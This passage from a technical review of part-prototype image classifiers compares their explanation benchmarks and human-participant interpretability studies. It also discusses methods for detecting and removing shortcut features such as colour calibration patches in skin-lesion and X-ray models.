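| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Target sensitivity | Mean score | Consistency |
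|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

ProtoFM's mean score of 0.92 is higher than that of any of the 24 combinations of model and explanation method in Hesse and colleagues' original benchmark. The mean scores match an average of five measures, made up of three explanation measures, accuracy and insensitivity to the background. All four models score at least 0.94 on the last two, which narrows the gaps between their means. Averaging only the three explanation measures gives 0.88 for ProtoFM and 0.40 for PIP-Net. The mean also leaves out consistency, on which ProtoFM scores well below PIP-Net.

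PIP-Net's perfect consistency score is compatible with its target sensitivity score of zero, because consistency measures where a prototype matches, while the label depends on the contents of the feature vector there. For example, a prototype might always match the beak, but the vector at that location might also encode the shape of the wing because of the mixing that causes spatial misalignment. A reader would then identify the part correctly but wrongly conclude that the beak determined the label.

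The exact zero may exaggerate the problem, because even an explanation that chose parts at random would sometimes choose the right ones. PIP-Net gives most classes a score close to zero for any one image, so some classes in the test may have had no contribution to divide among the parts. Its correctness of 0.58, slightly above ST-ProtoPNet's, suggests that its explanations are of some use.

ProtoViT's consistency score of zero also calls for caution. Turbé and colleagues found that its prototypes often match different parts in different images. However, their version of the measure counts a part only if a prototype's assignment to that part, multiplied by the prototype's contribution to the class score, exceeds 0.1. ProtoViT divides its class score among about 504 prototypes, so many contributions could be too small to pass that limit, whichever part the prototype matches. Its stability score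 of 0.98 would fit this explanation, since two empty lists of parts count as equal.

Janusz and colleagues report a FunnyBirds score of 0.73 for ProtoQuant, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. These figures may not be comparable with those of Turbé and colleagues, who adapted the calculation of part importance to their own models.

### Limits of the part labels

A CUB label is a single point, but a wing can cover a large area of the photograph. A prototype that always matches the wing tip may fail the test because its box never contains the labelled point, although a person would recognise the part at once. Enlarging the box creates the opposite error, because a large box near the head will contain several of the labels for the crown, forehead, eyes, beak and throat, whatever the prototype responds to. Turbé and colleagues criticise these fixed boxes and instead use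 the exact outlines in FunnyBirds, but its birds have five simple parts and no natural variation in plumage, lighting or pose.

Most of the scores also come from researchers who designed one of the competing models, and often the measure too. Nauta and colleagues introduced purity, Huang and colleagues consistency and stability, Zhu and colleagues distinctiveness, and Pardyl and colleagues part retrieval, and each team's model did best on its own measure. A model's good scores are more convincing when a rival team reports them. Zhu and colleagues found Huang and colleagues' model slightly more consistent than their own on DINOv2 ViT-B/14, and Turbé and colleagues reported a perfect consistency score for PIP-Net.

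A high score may also reflect the backbone more than the head. When Turbé and colleagues removed the loss that ties ProtoFM's prototypes to similarities between DINOv2 features, consistency on FunnyBirds fell from 0.65 to 0.37, the largest drop in their ablation. Much of ProtoFM's consistency thus comes from similarities that DINOv2 learned in pretraining.

How much of that knowledge the prototypes reveal still depends on the head. In Pardyl and colleagues' label-free comparison on birds, every method used a frozen DINOv2 backbone, but purity ranged from 0.07 for a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites each feature vector as a sum of a few learned directions) to 0.55 for DisParQ. ProtoQuant's codebook scored 0.25 and PIP-Net scored 0.37.

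## Studies with human participants

Part labels can show that a prototype usually lands on a beak, but not whether a person would recognise the beak or use the explanation well. Studies with human participants test this, but they mix four questions: whether a prototype looks coherent enough for a person to tell what it stands for, whether its match in a new photograph looks convincing, whether the person can predict what the model will do, and whether the person makes better decisions with the explanation than without it.

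An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a prototype might clearly show a wing but match a patch of tail.

### Whether a prototype looks coherent

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, compared six part-prototype models, all built on ResNet-18. One, SPARROW, is a version of ProtoPNet with extra loss terms meant to make its prototypes more coherent. The study also included ACE, which groups similar image regions into concepts but doesn't classify images. The photographs came from CUB-200-2011, Stanford Cars and a subset of ImageNet with seven classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

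The participants were paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test. They saw two prototypes from different models, each with the relevant region outlined, and could accept one, both or neither. They were instructed to imagine someone pointing at the region and saying that this was a bird "because of this part".

The table gives the percentage of prototypes that participants accepted. The last two columns come from separate experiments on matches and on predicting the model's label.

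| Method | Prototype accepted as clear | Match accepted as similar | Model's label guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | – |

Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but only about half of SPARROW's, despite SPARROW's special loss terms. The question was fairly easy to satisfy because it was about "a bird" rather than a particular species, so a wing would pass even if it looked the same in many species.

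Turbé and colleagues studied coherence in ProtoFM, which uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone. For each of its 77 prototypes on CUB, they drew 50 random photographs in which the prototype contributed to the prediction, and measured how many showed the same category, such as "breast" or "human". On average, 86 per cent did, and 17 prototypes reached 100 per cent. The study has no comparison model, and its result depends on how broad the categories are. A prototype that matched hands in some photographs and faces in others would count as consistent if the category were "human", but not if it were "hand".

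Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 people online to compare DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, a dictionary of visual concepts built on a network trained with images and captions. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how clearly a concept's best-matching patches all showed the same feature. Overall, DisParQ scored significantly higher than the other two methods, with the largest gap on birds. On PartImageNet, all three methods got similarly low ratings.

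Each method contributed only 21 concepts to the study, seven from each dataset. The significance tests compare participants' average ratings, so they suggest that other people would rate these concepts similarly. They are weaker evidence of how people would rate the rest of DisParQ's 1,024 concepts.

### Whether the match looks convincing

In their second experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers a prototype beside the region it matched in a new photograph. Workers judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar for every model, even TesNet, whose prototypes they had found very clear.

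The ranking of the models is less certain. When workers had to choose between two matches, they preferred ProtoPNet's to ACE's in 87 per cent of cases. When they could also answer "both" or "none", they accepted 31 per cent of ProtoPNet's matches in these pairings and 29 per cent of ACE's. Since the gap between the two models depends so much on the answers offered, differences of a few points in the table mean little.

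*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for testing visual explanations on people and uses it in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. It compares people's judgments of similarity with the models' own scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06, which is close to zero.

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks. A negative value seems to indicate agreement, probably because rank 1 is the model's best match. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and they conclude that people and the model judge similarity differently. But the reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 imply only ten data points, presumably one for each rank. With so few points, a negative correlation must be stronger than about −0.63 to be significant. The ProtoPNet result is therefore inconclusive, and the evidence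 that human and model judgments differ is much better for ProtoTree.

Davoodi and colleagues also noticed something odd while preparing their experiments. TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the seven-class ImageNet subset with only one prototype per class, although the prototypes and the regions they matched looked very unlike each other. (This was the researchers' own impression, since the workers did not rate these matches.)

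Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to tell the classes apart. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.30 to the fox prototype and at most 0.25 to each of the other six. The model labels the photograph correctly, even if people would not find a match of 0.30 convincing. The backbone also had an advantage because it had been pretrained on ImageNet, the source of these photographs. A model with few prototypes is easier to read, but they warn that its matches may become less convincing.

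### Whether people can predict the model

In the third experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and the regions they matched. They labelled each prototype with its class number and a confidence level, relative to 100 per cent for the strongest. Workers guessed which class the model had chosen, and for ProtoPNet they were right 96 per cent of the time.

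A worker could do well on this task without looking at the pictures, by picking the class number that appeared most often near the top of the list. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so each came with three class numbers, and the workers' success rate fell to 48.8 per cent for this method.

The experiment also left out the hardest cases, because it included only photographs that the model labelled the same way with its ten strongest prototypes as with all of them. ProtoPool met this condition for 12 per cent of bird images. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, it reproduced only 39 per cent of its original decisions.

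Kim and colleagues hid the class names and ProtoPNet's scores. In their *distinction task*, participants saw four explanations of the same bird photograph, each for a different species, and had to pick the one for the correct species. Participants were right 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They did better with GradCAM (71.2 per cent), a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary network's prediction.

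The models had classified all these photographs correctly, so the correct species was also the label that ProtoPNet had chosen, and participants in both studies were looking for it. They found it 96 per cent of the time in one study and 54.5 per cent in the other. The images and the answer options differed too, but the class numbers and confidence levels probably account for most of the gap. People can follow the arithmetic of the head when they see it, but they learn much less from the pictures alone.

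Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for hiding scores that the model uses, which is a fair objection to HIVE as a test of the whole explanation. But part-prototype classifiers are appealing because a person can see why two regions match, and HIVE comes closer to testing whether people can do this.

ProtoTree's poor result probably came from participants' difficulty in judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. The tree structure does not seem to be the cause, since participants answered 86.5 per cent of the questions correctly in a separate check with a simple decision tree. Kim and colleagues also showed only one path through ProtoTree and left the last two decisions to the participant, because pilot participants had found the full tree of 511 decisions overwhelming.

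Pardyl and colleagues tested a different kind of prediction. Participants saw patches that illustrated a concept, then chose which of four marked regions in a new photograph the model had assigned to that concept, or answered "none of the above".

| Method | All datasets | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
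| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net on birds is not significant. On PartImageNet it leads by 16 points, although participants had rated the two methods' concepts about equally inconsistent there. A concept can evidently look inconsistent and still be easy to locate, so coherence ratings are a poor substitute for this test.

Knowing where a concept occurs is not enough to know the label. In DisParQ, a decoder comes between the concepts and the label, and participants did not have to predict the decoder's output.

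### Whether people make better decisions

A user often has to decide whether to trust a single prediction. In HIVE's *agreement task*, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows the percentage of predictions on bird photographs that they believed.

| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
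| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4 | 67.2 |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped participants tell correct predictions from wrong ones slightly better than the other methods' explanations did, but participants still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. They believed ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its correct ones.

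If a ProtoPNet labels 800 of 1,000 birds correctly, then at the rates in the table a user would accept 586 correct labels and 107 wrong ones. About 85 per cent of the accepted labels would be correct, compared with 80 per cent of all the labels. But the user would also reject 214 correct labels along with 93 wrong ones. The user would therefore judge 68 per cent of the predictions correctly, while someone who ignored the explanations and accepted every label would be right 80 per cent of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because users who knew that the model was usually right would probably reject fewer labels.

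HIVE has no condition without explanations. Kim and colleagues left it out because, with the species names hidden, participants would have had no basis for their answers. The study therefore shows how often people believed a wrong prediction that came with an explanation, but not how much the explanation increased their belief. Showing the species names to bird experts, and explanations to only some of them, would measure that increase. Kim and colleagues suggest testing with experts.

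Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 per cent more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. Many of the accuracy losses reported for prototype heads are smaller than these figures. However, these preferences may not reflect how much the explanations helped. After participants learned how they had done on the task, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good".

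The two studies on large self-supervised backbones don't show whether the better features of DINOv2 help people catch a classifier's mistakes. Turbé and colleagues measured only coherence, and say the practical effect of ProtoFM's explanations is beyond the scope of their paper. Pardyl and colleagues tested coherence and whether people could locate a concept. Neither study asked participants to predict the model's label or to decide whether it was correct.

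### Confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read evidence as support for a conclusion one already has in mind. ProtoPNet's explanations make this easy. If the model wrongly labels a song sparrow as a Lincoln's sparrow, the explanation shows ten prototypes of Lincoln's sparrows, each beside a similar region of the photograph. The two species look alike, so a person checking the label finds ten resemblances but doesn't see the song sparrow prototypes, which might have matched even better. The distinction task reduces the bias by making people compare explanations for four species.

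Confirmation bias may not be the only cause. Some people tend to answer "yes" when they are unsure, which would raise belief in both correct and wrong predictions. A study could estimate this tendency by pairing some predictions with explanations taken from unrelated photographs.

### Why a plausible explanation may not be faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing. It is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what determined the model's output. People rate plausibility only from what they see, so if two models display the same pair of wings, raters will give both the same score, even if one model compared the wings and the other responded to something else in the image.

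Hoffmann and colleagues' ProtoPNets that relied on JPEG artefacts are an example. Raters would probably have approved of the matches, and asking more raters would not have exposed the problem.

In Turbé and colleagues' view, PIP-Net's results on FunnyBirds show the limits of evaluation by people alone. PIP-Net had consistent prototypes there but a target sensitivity of zero.

A low rating doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The matches that workers rejected in Davoodi and colleagues' study may be the ones that determined the label. If so, the explanation is accurate, and it shows that the model measures similarity differently from people.

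Asking people to predict a model's output can test whether an explanation is faithful, if the explanation doesn't already reveal that output. Kim and colleagues describe a design by Fel and colleagues, who first show participants examples of a model's predictions with explanations and then ask them to predict its output for a new image without an explanation. For a part-prototype classifier, the new images could include altered versions of familiar ones, such as a bird with its wing covered or a photograph without its compression artefacts. Participants who had learned from the explanations that the wing determined the label would expect the label to stay the same when the artefacts were removed, but they would often be wrong about Hoffmann and colleagues' models.

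## Finding and removing shortcuts through prototypes

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs. Those artefacts were invisible in the matched crops, but many shortcuts are visible. If a skin-cancer classifier relies on a coloured sticker that happens to appear beside harmless moles, one of its prototypes should show a sticker. A doctor who noticed the sticker could remove that prototype without knowing anything about the backbone.

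To remove a prototype that has learned a shortcut, researchers have tried setting its weights to zero, retraining the model with a penalty on prototypes that resemble it, and switching to a different set of final-layer weights that doesn't use it. With all of these methods, the backbone may still pass information about the shortcut to the remaining prototypes.

### How a pretrained backbone comes to carry shortcuts

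The sticker example resembles a real case in ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. About half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contain coloured elliptical patches, which are colour calibration charts.

A backbone pretrained on ImageNet can probably distinguish a bright elliptical patch from skin before it is trained on any lesion images. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever features lower the training loss. In this dataset, every image with a patch shows a benign lesion, while the lesion itself is often ambiguous, so fine-tuning favours features that detect the patch.

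In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on ISIC and three sets of X-rays, fine-tuning a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone with ImageNet weights on each dataset. On X-rays, PIP-Net's first training stage, which uses no labels, produced prototypes for text markers, tags and pieces of background, so these features were available before the model learned to predict diagnoses.

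Other shortcuts in X-rays come from the patient's characteristics. In the University of Twente's *Developing AI that doctors can trust*, Maurice van Keulen, one of PIP-Net's designers, describes a model that used wrinkled skin to detect fractures. Over 90 per cent of the X-rays of elderly people showed fractures, so signs of age predicted the fracture label.

It isn't always clear whether such a cue is a shortcut. In the hip model, the prototype with the most weight for "fracture" consistently matches the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, although the fracture is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the prototype may respond to arthritis and bone loss. These are also more common with age, but unlike wrinkled skin, weak bone is a plausible reason to expect a fracture.

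### What people found by inspecting prototypes

Visual inspection of the prototypes revealed several problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. A few hip X-rays had text in the upper right corner. One ankle prototype matched casts and splints, which come from follow-up visits that the researchers had meant to exclude. A prototype for metal implants in the hand led to an image labelled "normal" that plainly contained metal.

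The most serious finding was in the hip model. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 appeared only in one X-ray view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Immobile patients are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view alone predicts the label. Nobody could have detected this shortcut from the model's 94.0 per cent accuracy alone.

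Because inspection depends on someone noticing a shortcut, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, offer a more systematic check for mammograms in which radiologists have marked the abnormalities. They count a prototype as relevant if its patch covers the centre of a marked abnormality in at least one of the images that match it best. The remaining prototypes may be shortcuts. The test is lenient, since a prototype passes even if it covers only background in all the other images. Even so, Pathak and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a mammography model called BRAIxProtoPNet++ need to improve in relevance, purity and variety, although the models classify about as well as black-box ones.

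The approach also requires a prototype model that works on the task. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents a different interpretable classifier, reports that PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only two of 14 chest X-ray labels. It lists an AUROC of exactly zero for the other twelve. Giving every image the same score would yield 0.5, so the zeros probably indicate that training failed rather than that the model ranked every image backwards. PIP-Net may just need adapting to images that can have several labels.

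### Setting weights to zero: a worked example

To correct the skin-lesion model, Nauta and colleagues first identified the prototypes that matched coloured patches, using outlines of the patches from earlier research. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20 per cent of the places where it appeared overlapped an outline. They found 43 such prototypes and set their final-layer weights to zero, without retraining. The number of prototypes in use fell by only 38, from 113 to 75, perhaps because some of the 43 already had zero weight.

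They then pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions to test whether the model had depended on the patches. The table gives the percentage of images each version of the model labelled correctly.

| Test images | Original model | After zeroing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign, no patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
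| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The test set has 361 malignant images. The original model correctly classifies about 242 of them, but only 33 when they contain a patch, so the patch makes it miss 209 more. The corrected model correctly classifies about 250 without the patch and 237 with it, a difference of 13. Zeroing the weights therefore removed about 94 per cent of the patch's effect.

The correction also made the model label more images malignant, because it removed evidence only for the benign class. This adds about 26 false alarms among the roughly 1,450 benign photographs without patches.

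The original version is 0.6 points more accurate on the full test set, so someone who compared the two versions on that set would choose the wrong one. Its accuracy of 94.1 per cent is only 5.8 points above the 88.3 per cent that a model would score by calling every lesion benign.

PIP-Net's prototypes compete for each position, which may explain why such a simple correction worked. A prototype with zero weight no longer affects the class scores, but it still matches the position with the coloured patch strongly, so that position adds little to any other prototype. In ProtoPNet, prototypes do not compete this way, so a second prototype can match the same position just as strongly.

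Nauta and colleagues didn't measure the human effort. They point out that a person without patch outlines could check the prototypes by eye, since there are only about 119. At ten seconds each, this would take about 20 minutes. But in a 2025 poster, *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts*, Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues say that nobody had yet developed an interface to connect models like PIP-Net with clinical work. Geerdink works for the hospital group that supplied the X-rays and also co-authored the 2023 paper.

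### Disabling prototypes in the hip model

Nauta and colleagues also disabled all the hip prototypes tied to the emergency-room view. The model then gave both classes a score of zero for about half of the images with that view. In PIP-Net, this counts as abstaining, which is a safer failure than a wrong diagnosis because a doctor has to look at the image.

The zeros show that the model had no other evidence for its answer on those images, but some of the lost evidence may have been legitimate. A prototype that appears only in one view could respond to the view itself, such as the edge of the bed, or to a fracture as it looks from that angle. Disabling all such prototypes removes both kinds. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the corrected hip model, so it is also unclear how many correct diagnoses the hospital would lose.

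### ProtoPDebug: penalising forbidden prototypes

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced ProtoPDebug, which asks a person to mark bad prototypes and then trains the model to avoid them. One round has these steps:

1. The person sees each prototype with the five or ten training images that match it most strongly.
2. If a match looks like a shortcut, the program cuts out the matched region, passes it through the backbone and stores the resulting vectors in a "forbidden" set. The person can forbid the region for one class or for all of them.
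3. If a prototype looks especially good, its region goes into a "valid" set.
4. The program trains the model further with an added penalty for prototypes close to forbidden vectors and, if needed, a reward for prototypes close to valid ones.

The rounds continue until the person finds no more shortcuts. With $v$ classes, prototypes $\mathcal{P}_y$ for class $y$ and forbidden vectors $\mathcal{F}_y$, the penalty is

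$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v} \sum_y \; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_y,\; f \in \mathcal{F}_y} \text{sim}(p, f)$$

where sim is essentially ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity. A prototype that coincides with a forbidden vector has a similarity of 18.4 to it, given the constant in the paper. The penalty has a weight of 100 in the bird experiments, so training quickly pushes the prototype away.

In a controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species from CUB and added a coloured square to the training photographs of three of them, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. After feedback on one example of each square, ProtoPDebug did about as well on the test set as a ProtoPNet trained without any squares. IAIA-BL, a rival method that penalises prototypes for matching pixels a person has marked as irrelevant, didn't reach that level even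 with every training image marked. ProtoPDebug applies each forbidden square to all images, while an IAIA-BL mask covers only the image it was made for.

The other two tests used natural shortcuts. Bontempelli and colleagues looked for species that ProtoPNet recognised partly by their backgrounds, such as sky or branches, and corrected the model for the five worst affected. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many images of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The paper's table lists the gain as 0.08, but the class figures give 0.06. Four of the five species improved and one got slightly worse. Averaged over the ten prototypes, the share of the strongest activation that fell on relevant pixels rose from 0.72 to 0.88.

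The last test was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different collections, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. The test images came from two other collections. Three rounds of correction, mostly targeting matches outside the body or on arms and elbows, raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54.

Despite this doubling, the correction only turned a nearly useless classifier into one slightly better than chance. If the score is an average over the two classes, as in the experiment with squares, a model that answered "COVID" for every test image would score 0.26 and a coin toss would score about 0.49. Bontempelli and colleagues' breakdown of the errors confirms that the original model labelled too many images positive. They suggest that a medical expert could improve the corrected model further by marking which parts of the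 lungs matter.

ProtoPDebug can be used without retraining the backbone. According to the appendix, Bontempelli and colleagues froze the embedding layers so that training would change the prototypes instead. They also turned off projection because it tended to pull the prototypes towards shortcuts in the data. As a result, the corrected prototypes are no longer exact copies of training patches, which weakens the explanation that the person debugging the model used to find the shortcuts.

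### Proto-RSet: choosing another set of weights

Retraining takes time, and it may not produce the change the person asked for. Donnelly and colleagues instead keep the backbone and all the prototypes fixed and look for final-layer weights that work nearly as well without the unwanted prototype. Their method, Proto-RSet, is named after the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models of a given type whose loss is close to the minimum.

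A quadratic formula approximates the loss for final-layer weights $w$ near the best ones, $w^*$:

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\, (w - w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how fast the loss rises in each direction. All weight vectors with a loss below a chosen limit, usually 10 per cent above the minimum, form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. Removing prototype $j$ means keeping only the slice of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. If that slice is empty, the program warns the user that removing the prototype would push the loss above the limit. Each prototype may connect only to its own class, which shrinks $H$ from 160 billion entries to 4 million for a model with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes.

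Suppose a model has two similar prototypes with best weights of 2 and 1, a minimum loss of 0.50 and a limit of 0.55. The numbers are invented, with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.09 \\ 0.09 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting only the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.20, which is more than the limit allows. If the second weight is also raised to 2.8, the loss rises by 0.038, which is within the limit. Real models behave the same way. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

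The researchers tested the method with non-experts. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 CUB species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on VGG-19. They judged that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly focused on squares. Online participants then removed such prototypes through a simple interface.

The 31 participants whose work the researchers accepted removed 81 prototypes and took 34 minutes on average. The researchers rejected the work of another 20, who had either found no more than two of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes from images without squares. About two in five participants therefore failed, even though the shortcut was a bright square and they had been told to look for it.

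Donnelly and colleagues used four methods to apply each person's choices. The table shows the average computing time and the change in accuracy on validation images, which had no squares.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the weights | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Retraining the final layer with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
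| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Zeroing the weights lowers accuracy far more here than it did for PIP-Net. A species that loses half its prototypes gets a lower total score on every image, so the model predicts similar species instead unless the remaining weights rise. ProtoPDebug has the best average, but its results vary so much that a user could easily end up with a much worse model.

Proto-RSet needs about a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's computing time. Including the participants' own time, Proto-RSet takes roughly half an hour and ProtoPDebug two hours. A simpler alternative is to remove the prototypes and refit all the other final-layer weights, which preserved accuracy in Donnelly and colleagues' experiments with random removals. The main advantages of Proto-RSet are therefore its speed and its warning.

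The warning was useful on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs in seven categories. Donnelly and colleagues' model had 21 prototypes, and they wanted to remove ten that duplicated others or didn't focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The program blocked the removal of the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

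They avoided this by adding 25 randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes. Nine of these also showed mostly background, so they removed those nine along with the original ten. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original.

### Whether other prototypes still carry the shortcut

Zeroing weights and Proto-RSet leave the backbone unchanged, as did ProtoPDebug when Bontempelli and colleagues ran it, so none of these corrections removes a feature from the backbone. The coloured patch can still influence the label if it affects the similarity of any remaining prototype.

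In a model whose benign score is $2 s_A + s_B$, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be an image's similarity to prototype A, which shows a coloured patch, and prototype B, which shows smooth skin. Adding a patch to a photograph raises $s_A$ from 0 to 3. It also raises $s_B$ from 2.0 to 2.5, because the backbone mixes information between positions. The benign score therefore rises by 6.5. Deleting A reduces this increase to 0.5. But refitting the weights on the original training data, where patches still predict benign lesions, might raise the weight of B to 4, and the patch would then add 2.0.

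Refitting is therefore risky, because Proto-RSet evaluates every set of weights by its loss on the training data, which still contain the shortcut. This favours prototypes that carry traces of it. Donnelly and colleagues partly allowed for this in the user study by raising the loss limit to 20 per cent above the minimum. They also found that removing up to 100 random prototypes didn't reduce accuracy on any of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone. The remaining prototypes evidently contained much of the same information, so information about a shortcut could also remain after the prototypes that show it are removed.

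The HAM10000 model raises the same concern. One prototype that didn't focus on the lesion accounted for about 12 points of accuracy, yet replacing it with a few random patches caused no loss. The new patches may show real signs of disease that the first set of prototypes lacked, or their feature vectors may contain the same background information even though the patches look more relevant. The location of a match can't show which explanation is right, because the highlighted region can be misleading.

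The most direct check is a *counterfactual image*: the researcher adds or removes the shortcut, changing nothing else, and sees whether the predicted label changes. Nauta and colleagues did this with the pasted patches, and their result is the best evidence that deleting prototypes can work. The remaining effect of 3.6 points could come from other prototypes that still respond to the patch, or from the patch covering useful parts of the image.

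Donnelly and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected model still responds to squares, which they could have done by pasting the square of one species onto photographs of another. Their validation images contain no squares, so the accuracy figures show only how much accuracy is lost through the correction. They did inspect the prototypes again for one participant who had found all 27 on the researchers' list. About 0.5 per cent of the prototypes in the Proto-RSet model still focused on squares, compared with 6.3 per cent after ProtoPDebug. The participant had missed the seven that remained in the Proto-RSet model, and the researchers' list didn't include them either.

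Comparing accuracy across subgroups can reveal shortcuts that can't be tested by pasting something into an image. The corrected skin-lesion model is right on 99.9 per cent of benign photographs with patches but only 93.8 per cent of those without. If the model no longer relies on patches, something else must make the photographs with patches easier to classify. Their moles may look more obviously harmless, or the photographs may come from a particular clinic or camera, with lighting or skin tones that other prototypes recognise. Pasting a patch into a malignant photograph doesn't reproduce those differences, so the counterfactual test would miss them. Testing the model on malignant photographs from the same source as the benign ones with patches would help to distinguish between these explanations.

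A linear probe trained to predict whether a photograph contains a patch, instead of the diagnosis, can test whether the shortcut is still available to the head. The probe should use the scores of the remaining prototypes, since these are the final layer's only input. Probing the backbone's features would reveal little about the correction, because deleting a prototype doesn't change them. If the probe can't detect patches from the scores, the final layer, which is also linear, could hardly use patches for its diagnosis. The final layer might still ignore patches that the probe detects, so a counterfactual test would be needed to determine whether it uses them. Nauta and colleagues, Bontempelli and colleagues, and Donnelly and colleagues don't report such a probe.

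A model can also learn a new shortcut after a person forbids one. In ProtoPDebug's bird experiment, a person rejected a prototype of tree branches, and the next round of training produced a prototype of a chain that also tended to appear with that species. The person caught this second shortcut because the chain was visible, whereas a compression artefact would not have been.

### Correcting an ordinary head instead

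It is unclear whether prototypes make shortcuts easier to remove than an ordinary head does. Nauta and colleagues cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on a small set of images without the shortcut can correct the network's reliance on it. This method would suit ISIC well because about half of its benign photographs have no patches, so a researcher could refit an ordinary head on those and the malignant ones. None of the three debugging papers compares its method with this one on the same backbone.

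Disabling a PIP-Net prototype means setting the head's weights for one backbone output channel to zero, and the same can be done in an ordinary head. A researcher could use the patch outlines to find the ordinary network's channels that respond most to coloured patches, set their weights to zero, and repeat the test with pasted patches. If the ordinary network recovered as well as PIP-Net did, removing the shortcut would not require prototypes.

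Prototypes could still be necessary for discovering shortcuts. Refitting an ordinary head requires someone to know which images contain the shortcut, and the patches in ISIC were already well known. Nauta and colleagues found the emergency-room view in the hip X-rays by looking at prototypes. A fair comparison would give one group of radiologists the prototypes and another group heatmaps from the black-box counterpart, then count how many shortcuts each group found. Neither group would be told what was wrong with the data.
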